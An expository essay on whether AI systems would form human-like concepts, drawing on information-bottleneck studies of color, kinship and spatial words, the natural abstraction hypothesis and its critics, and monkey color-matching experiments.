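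The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has proposed that natural concepts are convex and that this helps make communication efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky constructed 971,525 perfectly convex color systems and found that many were far from efficient. They also proved that the most efficient system is sometimes not convex. For example, someone giving directions might need one word for "straight", whether forward or backward, and one for "turn", whether left or right. Neither word is convex, because each covers two opposite directions but none of the directions between them.

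Human languages resemble the best systems, but many other systems are just as efficient and have different boundaries, even when the color space and the needs are fixed. Carlsson and colleagues generated 800 artificial systems by picking random chips as category centers and assigning other colors mostly to the nearest center. They kept the complexity within the range of the WCS languages. All these systems were close to the curve, and they tended to be closer than the human ones. Yet 38 percent had an NID of at least 0.29 from every language in the survey. An AI could therefore name colors more efficiently than any human community and still have boundaries that no language has.

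### Kin, space and "here"

Charles Kemp and Terry Regier extended the approach to kinship in 2012, with a different measure of complexity. They defined kin terms using basic notions such as "parent", "older" and "female", and counted the rules in the shortest set that would produce a language's whole system. They measured information loss as the average divergence between the relative the speaker meant and the listener's guess. Kinship systems lie near the best available trade-offs between complexity and information loss, according to Le, Lindeman and Alhama's summary of the result in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*.

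Measuring complexity by counting rules also helps explain categories that are not convex. In Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, grandparents and grandchildren call each other by the same terms. Imel and Zaslavsky note that such a category is hard to reconcile with a requirement that categories be convex, because it skips the generations in between. But a short rule can define it, so it is simple by Kemp and Regier's measure.

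Spatial relations have no standard map like CIELAB and no obvious list of basic notions. Naveen Khetarpal and colleagues built a map by asking people to sort drawings of spatial scenes into piles. They counted two scenes as more similar when more people put them in the same pile. In 2009 they reported that the spatial terms of nine diverse languages divide this similarity space nearly optimally, grouping similar scenes and separating dissimilar ones. In 2013 they extended the analysis to the language Máíhɨki.

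Words such as "here" and "there" form a domain small enough for researchers to check every possible system. In papers from 2022 and 2023, Sihan Chen, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald distinguished nine meanings by combining three distances from the speaker with three roles (being at a place, going to it and coming from it). Older English had separate words for the roles, as in "here", "hither" and "hence". The researchers compared the systems of more than 200 languages with 21,146 theoretically possible ones and found that the real ones were close to the best trade-offs.

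That result held only under suitable assumptions about how often people need to express each meaning and how serious each misunderstanding is. The researchers defend their assumptions with evidence from psychology that people treat the goal of a movement differently from its source. They also found that real languages are more systematic than efficiency requires. A language that distinguishes going to a place from being there tends to do so at every distance, but such regularity does not make a language more efficient in the IB model.

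In *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Taroni, Moncla and Laforest (2026) looked for efficiency in translations instead of naming experiments. They treated each French spatial preposition, in its sentence from Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days*, as the thing to name and its English, German or Serbian translation as the name. They found 1,312 prepositions and could match 580 of them in all three languages.

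35 French speakers sorted 30 of the sentences into piles, and a model trained on their judgments estimated the similarities between the rest. The researchers then randomly scrambled 1, 5 or 10 percent of the translations. The more they scrambled, the further the results lay from the curve. This is weak evidence about boundaries, because translators try to preserve meaning and almost any random change will spoil it. Comparing the real prepositions with other sensible ways of dividing the same scenes would be more informative.

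### When every vocabulary is optimal

A speaker may confuse two shades of blue but hardly ever confuses a brother with a sister. Le and colleagues therefore leave out the uncertain meaning, so that the speaker names the relative directly. Complexity, C, is then the mutual information between relatives and words. They define information loss by the probability, r(u|w), that the listener gives to the right relative after hearing the word:

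L = −Σ p(u) q(w|u) log₂ r(u|w)

An ideal listener would use Bayes' rule to work out the probability from the speaker's habits and the communicative needs:

b(u|w) = q(w|u) p(u) / p(w)

Replacing log r with log b − log(b/r) splits the loss into two parts. The part with log b is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal listener hears the word. It equals the initial uncertainty, H(U), minus the information in the word, which is C. The other part is the average divergence between the ideal listener and the actual one. Together they give an identity:

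L = H(U) − C + E[D(b‖r)]

The last term measures how badly the listener understands the speaker's habits. It is never negative, so no vocabulary can have a loss below H(U) − C. For an ideal listener it is zero, so L = H(U) − C for every vocabulary. If speakers never confuse one relative with another and listeners are ideal, every naming system lies on the optimal curve, even one that groups relatives at random.

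Le and colleagues calculated complexity and loss for kin terms in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. All four languages were exactly on the curve when listeners were ideal, and moved away from it as simulated listeners made random errors more often. The identity guarantees both results, so neither is evidence that the boundaries in these languages are well placed. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a vocabulary too vague to be useful also counts as optimal by this measure.

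Sibling terms are a simple example of the problem. Suppose people refer equally often to older brothers, younger brothers, older sisters and younger sisters, so that H(U) is 2 bits. A language with one word for brothers and one for sisters uses each word half the time, so its complexity is 1 bit. Its loss is also 1 bit, because listeners don't learn the sibling's relative age. A language with one word for older siblings and one for younger siblings has the same complexity and the same loss, but its listeners don't learn the sibling's sex. Yet the NID between the two languages is 1, the maximum, as it was between naming colors by hue and by lightness.

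Changing the needs does not completely remove the tie. The table also gives figures for a community where nine out of ten references are to older siblings, split evenly between brothers and sisters.

| Sibling words | Complexity, equal needs | Loss, equal needs | Complexity, mostly older | Loss, mostly older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.47 |
| By sex | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
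| By relative age | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Older brothers with younger sisters, and the reverse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Older brother / older sister / younger sibling | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| Four words | 2 | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |

Complexity and loss always add up to H(U), which is 2 bits with equal needs and 1.47 bits when people mostly talk about older siblings. In the second community, the three-word Turkish system loses only a tenth of a bit because it merges only the siblings that people seldom mention. Naming by sex is now much more informative than naming by age, but it still ties with the bizarre system that groups older brothers with younger sisters, so needs alone can't exclude that system.

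A *similarity space*, a description of which things are close to which, can exclude the system that pairs older brothers with younger sisters and younger brothers with older sisters. Suppose again that speakers need to refer to all four kinds of sibling equally often, but that they always know a sibling's sex and are wrong about relative age one time in five, as they might be with other people's siblings. All three ways of pairing the siblings still have a complexity of 1 bit. Naming by sex has an accuracy of 1 bit, because the word is always right about the sex. The other two have an accuracy of only 0.28 bits, because they depend on relative age. An older brother is now closer to a younger brother than to an older sister, and only naming by sex, which groups the closer siblings together, is on the curve.

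Kemp and Regier avoided the tie by using basic notions instead of a similarity space. Expressed in those notions, "male sibling" is a short rule, while "older male or younger female sibling" is a long one.

We can therefore predict little about where boundaries will fall from efficiency alone, without specifying which things are similar and which ones matter. An AI system should match human boundaries only as far as it treats the same things as similar and has the same needs. A system that learned about families from records with reliable birth dates but frequent errors about sex would do best to name siblings by age. It would solve the same problem as people equally well, but its sibling terms would have an NID of 1 from the English ones.

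### Where the similarities and needs come from

The model's success with color depends on CIELAB, a scale based on human vision. That is a reasonable starting point for explaining human languages, but it means the results do not predict the categories of a system that sees color differently. In other domains, researchers have to decide for themselves how similar things are, and Le and colleagues complain that these choices are often ad hoc in domains with a few separate items.

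Another problem with sorting tasks is that people may sort things by the words of their own language. In Taroni and colleagues' study, the participants were all native French speakers sorting French sentences. If French categories shaped their piles, the similarity space partly reflects French vocabulary. The best evidence against this concern is Carstensen's finding that speakers of Chichewa and Máíhɨki sorted spatial scenes more by a shared pattern than by their own words. So sorting can reveal similarities that are not specific to one language, at least when the materials are pictures.

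Communicative needs are harder to measure than similarities. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred them from color names, which risked circular reasoning, because needs inferred from a vocabulary tend to make that vocabulary look efficient. They reduced the risk by testing the model on languages that had not contributed to the estimate, and by assuming the same needs for every language. But that assumption rules out differences in need between communities, which the theory would lead us to expect.

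Le and colleagues estimated how often speakers of each language need to refer to each relative by counting phrases such as "my mother" in large collections of text. English speakers usually say "my brother" without saying whether he is older or younger, so the researchers split those references evenly between the two. Counting words cannot show how often people need a distinction that their language does not make, but a theory of boundaries has to explain why the language does not make it.

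Independent evidence suggests that communicative needs have some influence. Regier and colleagues found in 2016 that languages in cold regions are less likely to use one word for both snow and ice. Edward Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that languages convey warm colors more precisely than cool ones because people talk more about warm-colored objects. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues replied in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) that the structure of perception could explain that pattern by itself, but they also found signs of communicative need in color naming beyond what perception would predict.

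Needs can change the shape of the best categories as well as their number. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld simulated 21 meanings in a row, numbered from −10 to 10, in which each number meant the same as its negative. With equal needs, vocabularies closer to the optimum had more convex categories, with a correlation of 0.78. When they put 91 percent of the need on the two ends of the row, the correlation was −0.95. The two ends mean the same thing, so an efficient vocabulary has one word for both that doesn't cover the meanings between them.

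Imel and Zaslavsky prove an extreme version of this point for one-dimensional domains, such as a circle of hues. For any system of convex categories, they construct a pattern of needs under which its words convey nothing, because everything people talk about falls under a single word. For example, the words "red", "yellow" and "blue" would not help painters who used only blues to tell their colours apart. Under the same needs, another convex system with the same number of words would convey as much as that number allows.

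Most of an AI system's training involves no conversations of this kind, but its training data and objective similarly help determine which distinctions matter. A distinction that rarely affects the system's errors has little influence on the concepts it learns, just as a chip that nobody mentions has little influence on a language's categories. A language model learns from text about things people found worth writing about, so its concepts may be shaped by something like human communicative needs. This is less likely for a system trained to sort packages by weight.

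### Learning as a rival explanation

Languages might also have efficient categories because people find those categories easy to learn. In 2020, Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik found that a neural network learned convex color categories more easily than non-convex ones, and concluded that ease of learning explains why languages share certain features of meaning.

Carlsson and colleagues tested whether ease of learning is enough to explain human color categories. They divided the color chart into vertical stripes, so that a color's name depended only on its hue, not its lightness. The stripes were highly convex, and neural networks that saw some examples generalized to the rest at least as well as they did for real color systems. But the stripes were not especially efficient and did not look like human categories. Artificial systems built around random centers were also as easy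 to learn as the real ones. Ease of learning can explain why color categories are not scattered across the chart, but not why people choose some compact categories over others.

In *iterated learning*, a language passes along a chain of learners, each learning from the output of the one before, so small biases add up over the generations. In 2013, Jing Xu and colleagues started such chains with random color categories, which the human learners gradually turned into systems like those of the World Color Survey. In 2015, Carstensen and colleagues showed that the categories had also become more informative, and reported similar findings for spatial relations.

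Jon Carr and colleagues disputed that explanation in 2020. Using a mathematical model and experiments with people, they argued that learning only makes systems simpler, and that any pressure to be informative has to come from communication. If so, learnability is part of the efficiency explanation rather than an alternative to it, because it accounts for why the systems are simple.

Simulations by Carlsson and colleagues mostly support this division of labor. When neural networks only learned from one another, their color systems tended to be simpler than human ones, and about 6 percent of the chains ended with a single word for every color. When the networks only communicated, without passing the language on, many systems became more complex than any in the survey. When the networks did both, their systems fell within the human range of complexity. The systems that came from learning alone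 were still quite efficient for their complexity, which partly supports Carstensen's side.

The dispute remains open. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues concluded in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (2022) that learning alone could be enough to the extent that words mirror the structure of what they name. Imel, Culbertson and colleagues argue in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression* (2025) that the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy already operates when people learn.

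AI systems may divide the world differently from people because they may not learn under the same limits. Children have to learn a vocabulary from a modest number of examples, and a distinction that is hard to learn can disappear within a few generations. A large language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it can keep distinctions that human learners would have lost, even if it represents the same similarities and has the same communicative needs.

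## Does the world itself fix the concepts? Theorems and objections

Efficiency leaves open which things are similar and which ones matter. Some theorists think the world itself settles much of this, because its parts depend on one another in ways that any good predictor has to track. If so, very different minds would have reason to form the same concepts. But the same observations fit many sets of concepts, a problem philosophers noticed long before large neural networks existed.

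### Many concepts for the same observations

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed an invented color word, "grue". It applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Linguists use "grue" differently, as a label for words that cover both green and blue, such as Vietnamese *xanh*, which a reader's comment on Language Log's *Grue and bleen* (2019) illustrates with the sky and a leaf. Every emerald examined so far is both green and, in Goodman's sense, grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second statement implies that emeralds not examined before t are blue.

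Whether the definition of "grue" mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date is not a good reason to reject it. Suppose "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

W. V. O. Quine made a related problem famous. Two theories can agree about everything anyone could observe and still describe the world in completely different terms. *SJEPA* (2026) contains a short proof of this for systems that learn by prediction. Suppose a network represents the current situation by internal values, z, and uses a rule, F, to calculate the next ones. Recode all the values with any reversible function, h, and replace F with

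F̃(z) = h(F(h⁻¹(z)))

Two networks can make the same predictions while keeping track of different variables. One might track the positions of two balls, for example, and the other their average position and the gap between them. One network may use a much more complicated rule than the other, so a preference for simple rules can narrow the choice. But the simplest description isn't guaranteed to use physically meaningful variables.

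In practice, concepts vary much less than these arguments allow. As Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*, babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. The question is whether something in the world rules out those meanings, or only something in the babies.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

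An *abstraction* is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what it will do to the rest of a gearbox. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the structure of the world leads a wide variety of minds to the same high-level concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, divided the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021):

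- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away from the system.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth's main argument for abstractability is that noise and chaos destroy most details. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict where any of them will be. The number of balls, the volume of the box and the total energy stay the same, so a mind predicting anything about the box much later can use little else.

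*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) shows that convergence combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. One is that most minds use abstractions from the same small set, though each may learn only some of them. Another is that a general intelligence can learn the ones it lacks, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples.

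A further claim is that the stock of abstractions is roughly *discrete*, with gaps between one and the next. A system could track a gear's speed and temperature separately, or it could track only a mixture, such as the speed plus twice the temperature, or plus 2.1 times the temperature. If minds used such mixtures freely, there would be endlessly many slightly different concepts and no reason for two minds to settle on the same one. For color, discreteness is the most doubtful of these claims, since shades run into one another.

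### A theorem about translation

Wentworth and David Lorell asked when one mind can be certain that its concepts translate into another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of everything they might see there. This assumption sets Goodman's problem aside, because users of "grue" and "green" may expect different things, but Quine's problem remains. Alice explains the connection between the two parts with a hidden, or *latent*, variable A, and Bob with a different one, B.

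A latent variable *mediates* between the parts if it explains everything they have in common. Once Alice knows its value, learning about one part gives her no new information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) P(X₂ | A)

A variable is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to work it out:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any moderately large chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the molecules in two well-separated chunks move independently, so temperature also mediates.

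The first theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. Suppose that B mediates and A is redundant, but that someone who knows B is still unsure about A. Looking at X₁ would reveal A, which would give them information about X₂, since A is also a function of X₂. But because B mediates, X₁ can't provide any information about X₂ once B is known. B must therefore determine A.

The second theorem concerns translation. Suppose Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. If Alice's is also redundant, then by the first theorem she can compute it from whatever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob might use a full record of X₁ as his latent, which mediates because learning X₂ can't add to what he knows about X₁. Alice's latent is a function of that record only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob might instead use a record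 of X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. Alice can therefore guarantee a translation if and only if her latent is natural. If both have natural latents, each can compute the other's.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorems allow for this. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records the majority side, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, and the majority side is usually the same in both. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority side in the other. The general theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the majority side.

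The theorem guarantees that concepts can be translated, but it doesn't determine which concepts a mind uses. Bob could satisfy its conditions with a complete record of X₁ and no concept of temperature. Alice's concept would be a function of his record, but he might never have computed it. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that minds will often use natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so it suits a mind with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be determined from either part alone, which is useful when a mind can't rely on any single observation.

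### Blue, "uncle" and "on"

Wentworth and Lorell mention the color of a bicycle as an example of redundancy, because any small patch of the frame reveals it. They do not ask where one color category ends and another begins, but their conditions can be tested on a small case. Suppose bicycles come equally often in the colors of the eight-chip example, with two light and two dark shades each of green and blue. If each patch shows the shade exactly, two patches of the same bicycle share 3 bits of information. The table shows how much information they still share once Alice knows the value of her latent variable. If the variable mediates, this amount must be zero.

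| What Alice keeps track of | Can each patch reveal it? | Information the patches still share (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact shade | Yes | 0 |
| Green / light blue / dark blue | Yes | 1.5 |
| Green / blue | Yes | 2 |
| Light / dark, whatever the hue | Yes | 2 |

All four variables are redundant, but only the exact shade is a natural latent. If Alice knows only that a bicycle is blue, seeing that one patch is dark still tells her that the others are dark. The theorem guarantees that anyone who can fully explain why the patches match can compute the English categories, the Russian ones and any others, but it gives no reason to prefer one set over another. This fits the finding that English speakers could sort blues almost exactly as Russian speakers did.

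A boundary would be natural if the shades came in clusters. Suppose a factory dips every tile in one of two vats, and each vat leaves random speckles whose colors vary around that vat's average. A large patch of a tile is enough to tell which vat was used, and the speckles on two patches have nothing else in common, so the vat is a natural latent with exactly two values. Even then, two people who agree about every tile from the factory could disagree about a turquoise tile from somewhere else. A chart of color chips has no such clusters, because its makers sample the whole range of colors.

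The theorem also applies to some observers who see differently. Suppose a camera records everything a human eye does, and infrared as well. The eye's readings are then a function of the camera's, so whatever explains why the camera's readings of two patches match also explains why the eye's readings match. A system using the camera can therefore compute the shades that people see. Translation works in only one direction, because people cannot compute everything the camera records from their own concept of shade.

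For "uncle", let X₁ and X₂ be accounts of the same family by two relatives who know it well. Each account is enough to reconstruct the family tree, and the accounts agree because both describe the same tree. The tree is therefore a natural latent. English, Hindi and Hawaiian kin terms are all functions of the tree, but so are groupings that no language uses.

Other observations of the same family would favor different categories. On average, a child shares about a quarter of its DNA with an uncle, an aunt, a grandparent or a half-sibling. Measuring either of two large, separate stretches of DNA would give roughly that figure. A system that learned about families only from DNA might therefore group an uncle with a grandmother, a category English has no word for.

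"Uncle" could also be natural as a concept in English text, whatever its standing in biology. Either half of a large library of English books is enough to work out whom English speakers call an uncle, because the writers follow the same convention. That makes the convention close to a natural latent of English text. By the same reasoning, the Hindi division of uncles is a natural latent of Hindi text, so there is reason to expect a language model trained on both languages to learn both ways of dividing uncles.

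The word "on" illustrates a further problem: the answer depends on what the two observations are. Suppose there are four equally common scenes: an apple in a bowl, a book in a tight case, a cup on a table and a cap on a pen. If X₁ and X₂ are the results of turning each pair of objects upside down on two occasions, the book and the cap stay in place while the apple and the cup fall. The natural latent is therefore tightness of fit, which Korean *kkita* marks. If X₁ and X₂ are instead two photographs, which show whether one thing is inside the other but not how tightly it fits, the natural latent is the English distinction between "in" and "on". The normalized information distance between these two latents is 1, the maximum, although the scenes are the same. A mind that has to predict both the photographs and the falls needs both distinctions, and can work out the English and Korean words from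 them.

### Gaps in the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner had already raised this dependence on the choice of variables as an objection to earlier versions of the theory. Their example is a pair of particles that are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either particle's position is enough to determine the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, which contain the same information as the two positions. The side can't be determined from the distance, so it is no longer redundant.

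Wentworth replied that the world itself suggests how to divide it up, because things mostly affect what is near them in space and time. This is a reasonable argument against variables that mix distant particles, but it doesn't help with "on", because turning a cup over and photographing it are both ordinary ways to observe a small region. The choice between them depends on whether the observer cares about things falling out.

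Another objection is that information theory doesn't account for the effort of decoding. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so the output can contain all the information in the original message and still be unreadable. As Chan, Lang and Jenner point out, people who hope that AI systems will share our concepts usually mean that translation will be fairly easy. Wentworth accepted this criticism in 2023 and said that encoding had become the main focus of the work, but the 2025 theorems still guarantee only that a translation exists.

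The critics also objected that many of the results held only in an infinite limit, such as infinite distance. A gear's rotation matters nearby but not in another galaxy, so a theory about infinite distance would leave it out. The 2025 theorems largely avoid this problem because they apply to two finite parts of the world and allow for errors.

Also, no theorem shows that natural abstractions are discrete. A natural latent combines everything that the parts share into one package, so the translation theorem doesn't separate hue from lightness or a gear's speed from its temperature. And no theorem shows that a wide variety of minds will end up using natural abstractions.

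Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with the first gap by dividing the package into parts. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks. Each notebook is labeled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label, and the aim is to carry as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations, the equations should have their own notebook with both labels. Otherwise the clerk would carry them twice for a visitor with questions about both subjects.

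Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect sets of notebooks for the same questions must approximately correspond. If several questions about the four scenes with apples, books, cups and caps depend on tightness and several others on enclosure, the best library has one notebook for each, rather than a single notebook that mixes them. This comes closer than natural latents to an account of separate concepts. But nearly perfect sets of notebooks don't always exist, and the theory still doesn't consider how much computation is needed. It also takes the questions as given, so two minds with different questions may need different concepts. Eisenstat regards that as more realistic than Wentworth's approach, which he thinks implies a single correct way to represent the world.

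### Must the minds already be alike?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. For each of four conditions, it considers whether a defender of the hypothesis would accept a failure to converge as evidence against the hypothesis.

The first condition is similar sensors. If one system sees through a color camera and another through a black-and-white one, only the first may form a concept of blue, and a defender of the hypothesis would presumably attribute that difference to the cameras. The second is a similar environment. Someone from North Sentinel Island, whose people have almost no contact with the outside world, probably has no concept of a laptop, but nobody would count that against the hypothesis.

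The third condition is similar constraints. In a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, for example, a player might earn points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 positions. A program that has to be short will instead use an abstraction, treating the top and bottom halves as two categories, and will play equally well.

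The fourth condition is similar goals. If a second short program gets the same grid but earns points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the central square, it will probably form the categories "edge" and "center" instead. Half of the 20 edge pixels and half of the 16 central ones are in the top half of the grid, so the two ways of dividing it are unrelated by the measure used for color words (a normalized information distance of 1).

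If the hypothesis requires all four conditions, it amounts to little more than the claim that identical systems form identical concepts. The critic therefore asks defenders either to name abstractions that stay the same when sensors, constraints and goals change, or to specify how similar systems must be for their concepts to converge.

Wentworth, replying in the comments, accepted only the second condition, a mostly shared environment. He argued that different sensors make convergence harder, but that capable minds overcome the difficulty. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, yet they developed concepts of all three once science and technology made those concepts useful. Wentworth agreed that if different constraints or goals prevented convergence, this would be among the clearest evidence against the hypothesis, but only if the systems had goals that reward general abilities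 and had acquired those abilities. Weaker or narrower systems may learn different subsets of the natural abstractions.

Wentworth argues that nearly all highly capable systems should use the natural abstractions, because reasoning can't be both efficient and correct without them. A mind could avoid abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but this might take exponentially more computation or data. It could also use abstractions that don't fit the world, but its predictions would be less accurate.

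The first step of this argument has some mathematical support. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can pursue a large enough family of multi-step goals. Any such agent must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, and an algorithm can extract that model from the agent's choices alone. For goals that chain n smaller goals together, the error in each extracted probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the theorem doesn't specify which variables the agent's model uses, so it doesn't solve Quine's problem.

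The pixel game is a weak counterexample to the hypothesis, since its players need no general abilities. It also starts from a random arrangement. If the pixels are independent, no part of the grid carries information about any other, so there is nothing for a natural latent to explain. The categories come entirely from the scoring. Another commenter on the essay accepts this and asks what would happen if both programs played on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, which would give it a reason to learn the other's categories. An AI system could have the same reason to learn people's categories, because people act on them.

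Still, the game shows that goals can create useful categories where the world provides none, and some human categories may have arisen this way. The critic's example from nature is the dance honeybees use to direct other bees to flowers. Biologists can understand it, but only after years of study that most people have no reason to undertake. Being able to learn a concept is different from having it by default, and an engineer who relies on an AI system's concepts usually needs the system to have them already.

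### Convergence as in evolution

Sharks, dolphins and extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies, because they all had to move fast through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks, because they have no backbone. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, proposes that minds come to share concepts in a similar way. Learners under similar pressures and in similar environments reach similar concepts, but a change in the learner's design, training or goals may lead to different ones.

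The pressure in the essay comes mainly from the need to save memory and computation. A full physical description of an apple would have about 10²⁵ variables. Treating the apple as one object with a position and a speed removes nearly all of them, so almost any learner should have the concept of a body in space. Other concepts depend on more specific conditions. Aliens of about our size might share our concepts of containers, liquids and paths, while a species that relies on smell or sonar would have different concepts from one that relies on sight. A learner would need contact with people or their writings to acquire concepts such as money and promises.

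The convergent abstraction hypothesis is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis because it treats convergence as a fact about learning, not as proof that the concepts belong to the world. Most evidence for natural abstractions therefore supports it too, but the reverse does not hold, since similar learners may agree only because they are similar. The essay's main example of fragile agreement is image classifiers, which label ordinary photographs much as people do but mislabel them after tiny changes that people barely notice. The author worries that AI systems' moral concepts might be equally fragile.

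Replies to the essay focus on whether the two hypotheses really differ. One commenter points out that some of the pressures, such as the need to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to almost every learner. If these pressures are enough for convergence, the convergent hypothesis becomes the natural abstraction hypothesis. But the natural abstraction hypothesis is much less interesting if convergence also requires similar bodies or goals. So the disagreement is about how many similarities are necessary, and the answer may vary by concept.

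In another exchange, a commenter argues that concepts are clusters of similar things, and that clusters depend on how you measure similarity. For example, colors that are close together when described by amounts of red, green and blue light may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Natural concepts would then require a natural measure of similarity. A defender replies that information theory avoids this problem. Suppose dots are drawn at random from two sources and then distorted until no clusters are visible. The shortest description of the dots still includes two sources, so a learner can recover the two categories without any measure of distance.

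The defender is right about the dots, which are like the tiles from two vats. But the example assumes there are two sources to find. If shades vary continuously and can be reversibly distorted, there is no division for information theory to recover, so something else, such as people's eyes and needs, has to determine which differences matter.

### What each view predicts

None of these works makes detailed predictions about color, kin and space, but some follow fairly directly.

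| Domain | Natural abstraction hypothesis | Convergent abstraction hypothesis | *Abstractions are not Natural* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Capable systems can represent the shades people see, even if they have other sensors and goals | Boundaries are similar if the systems have similar sensors, training and uses for color | New sensors or goals bring new categories |
| Kin | Capable systems that deal with families can represent parentage, sex and generation | Systems trained on human writing learn human kin terms, while systems trained on DNA may not | Systems with no use for families have no kin concepts |
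| Space | Capable systems can represent contact, enclosure and tightness | Systems that handle objects of human size learn similar relations | Categories follow the task, such as stacking or packing |

The natural abstraction hypothesis makes its safest predictions about the distinctions from which human categories are built, rather than the boundaries of those categories. If the boundaries of everyday words were natural abstractions, Berinmo, Korean and Hawaiian would already be evidence against the hypothesis, since their speakers are generally intelligent and live in the same physical world as everyone else, yet their words draw different boundaries. This weakens the claim of human-compatibility, because everyday words often group things more coarsely than a natural latent would, and in ways that vary between languages. The claim of discreteness gets some support from the few shared peaks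 in people's choices of the best red, yellow, green and blue. But all those people have human eyes, so the convergent abstraction hypothesis explains the peaks at least as well.

It would be strong evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis if a highly capable, general system worked with colored objects every day, and its sensors registered the differences between the shades people see, but it did not distinguish those shades. So would a series of capable systems whose concepts changed smoothly as researchers varied the systems' goals, because that would contradict the claim that abstractions are discrete. The convergent abstraction hypothesis would be hard to defend if learners with nearly the same sensors, data and limits regularly drew different boundaries. The argument in *Abstractions are not Natural* would fail for any concept that stayed the same in systems with very different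 sensors, constraints and goals.

Agreement among similar systems fits all three views, so human languages alone, whose speakers are all human, can't decide between them.

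## Experiments on learners without human language

Experiments on other learners can help show whether people's categories are similar because people share eyes, brains, surroundings or something else. Macaque monkeys have nearly the same color vision as people but no language, and young infants have human brains but no color words. Researchers can also train a neural network, which has no human brain, on a human task such as recognizing objects or signaling colors to a partner, without giving it a human vocabulary. If such a learner draws human-like boundaries, whatever it shares with people may be enough to produce them.

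### Monkeys matching colors

Rewarding a monkey for sorting colors teaches it the experimenter's categories, which makes it hard to find the boundaries of its own. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, avoided this problem by rewarding monkeys only for exact matches and then studying their mistakes. On each trial, a monkey saw a colored disc for three-quarters of a second and then, after a short delay, four discs, one of them identical to the first. It chose a disc by looking at it, and earned a drink only for choosing the identical one. The discs came in 64 hues of equal lightness and saturation, spaced evenly around a circle in CIELUV, a scale with the same purpose as CIELAB. Four adult male rhesus macaques completed 209,456 trials.

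Mistakes can reveal categories because people who try to match a color from memory tend to err toward the center of its category. After seeing a reddish orange, they are more likely to pick a typical orange than an even redder one. In earlier experiments of this kind, English speakers' errors leaned toward pink, orange, green and blue. The monkeys' errors, averaged over all four animals, leaned toward only two colors, a peach and a teal.

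Even these two are probably not categories. If some shades of teal look more alike than their distances in CIELUV imply, a monkey will often pick a teal by mistake simply because several of them look right. A real category should make the monkey mistake a shade for a neighbor closer to the category's center more often than the reverse, whereas an uneven scale alone should make the two mistakes equally common.

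Garside and colleagues fitted a model of each kind to the data, with the same number of adjustable parameters. The uneven-scale model explained the monkeys' errors better, by 1,214 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. A gap of 10 points counts as strong evidence. When they reanalyzed earlier data from people in the same way, the category model explained the errors better, by 721 points, although they think both effects are present in people.

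One monkey also had a bias toward pea green, and its errors there had the lopsided pattern of a true category. The other animals showed only hints of individual biases. Garside and colleagues conclude that macaques can form color categories but don't share any, so perception alone is not enough to produce categories shared across a population. The pea-green result is evidence that the method can detect a category. But it comes from a single animal with a small lesion in its visual cortex, and even for that animal, the uneven scale explained the errors as a whole better than categories did.

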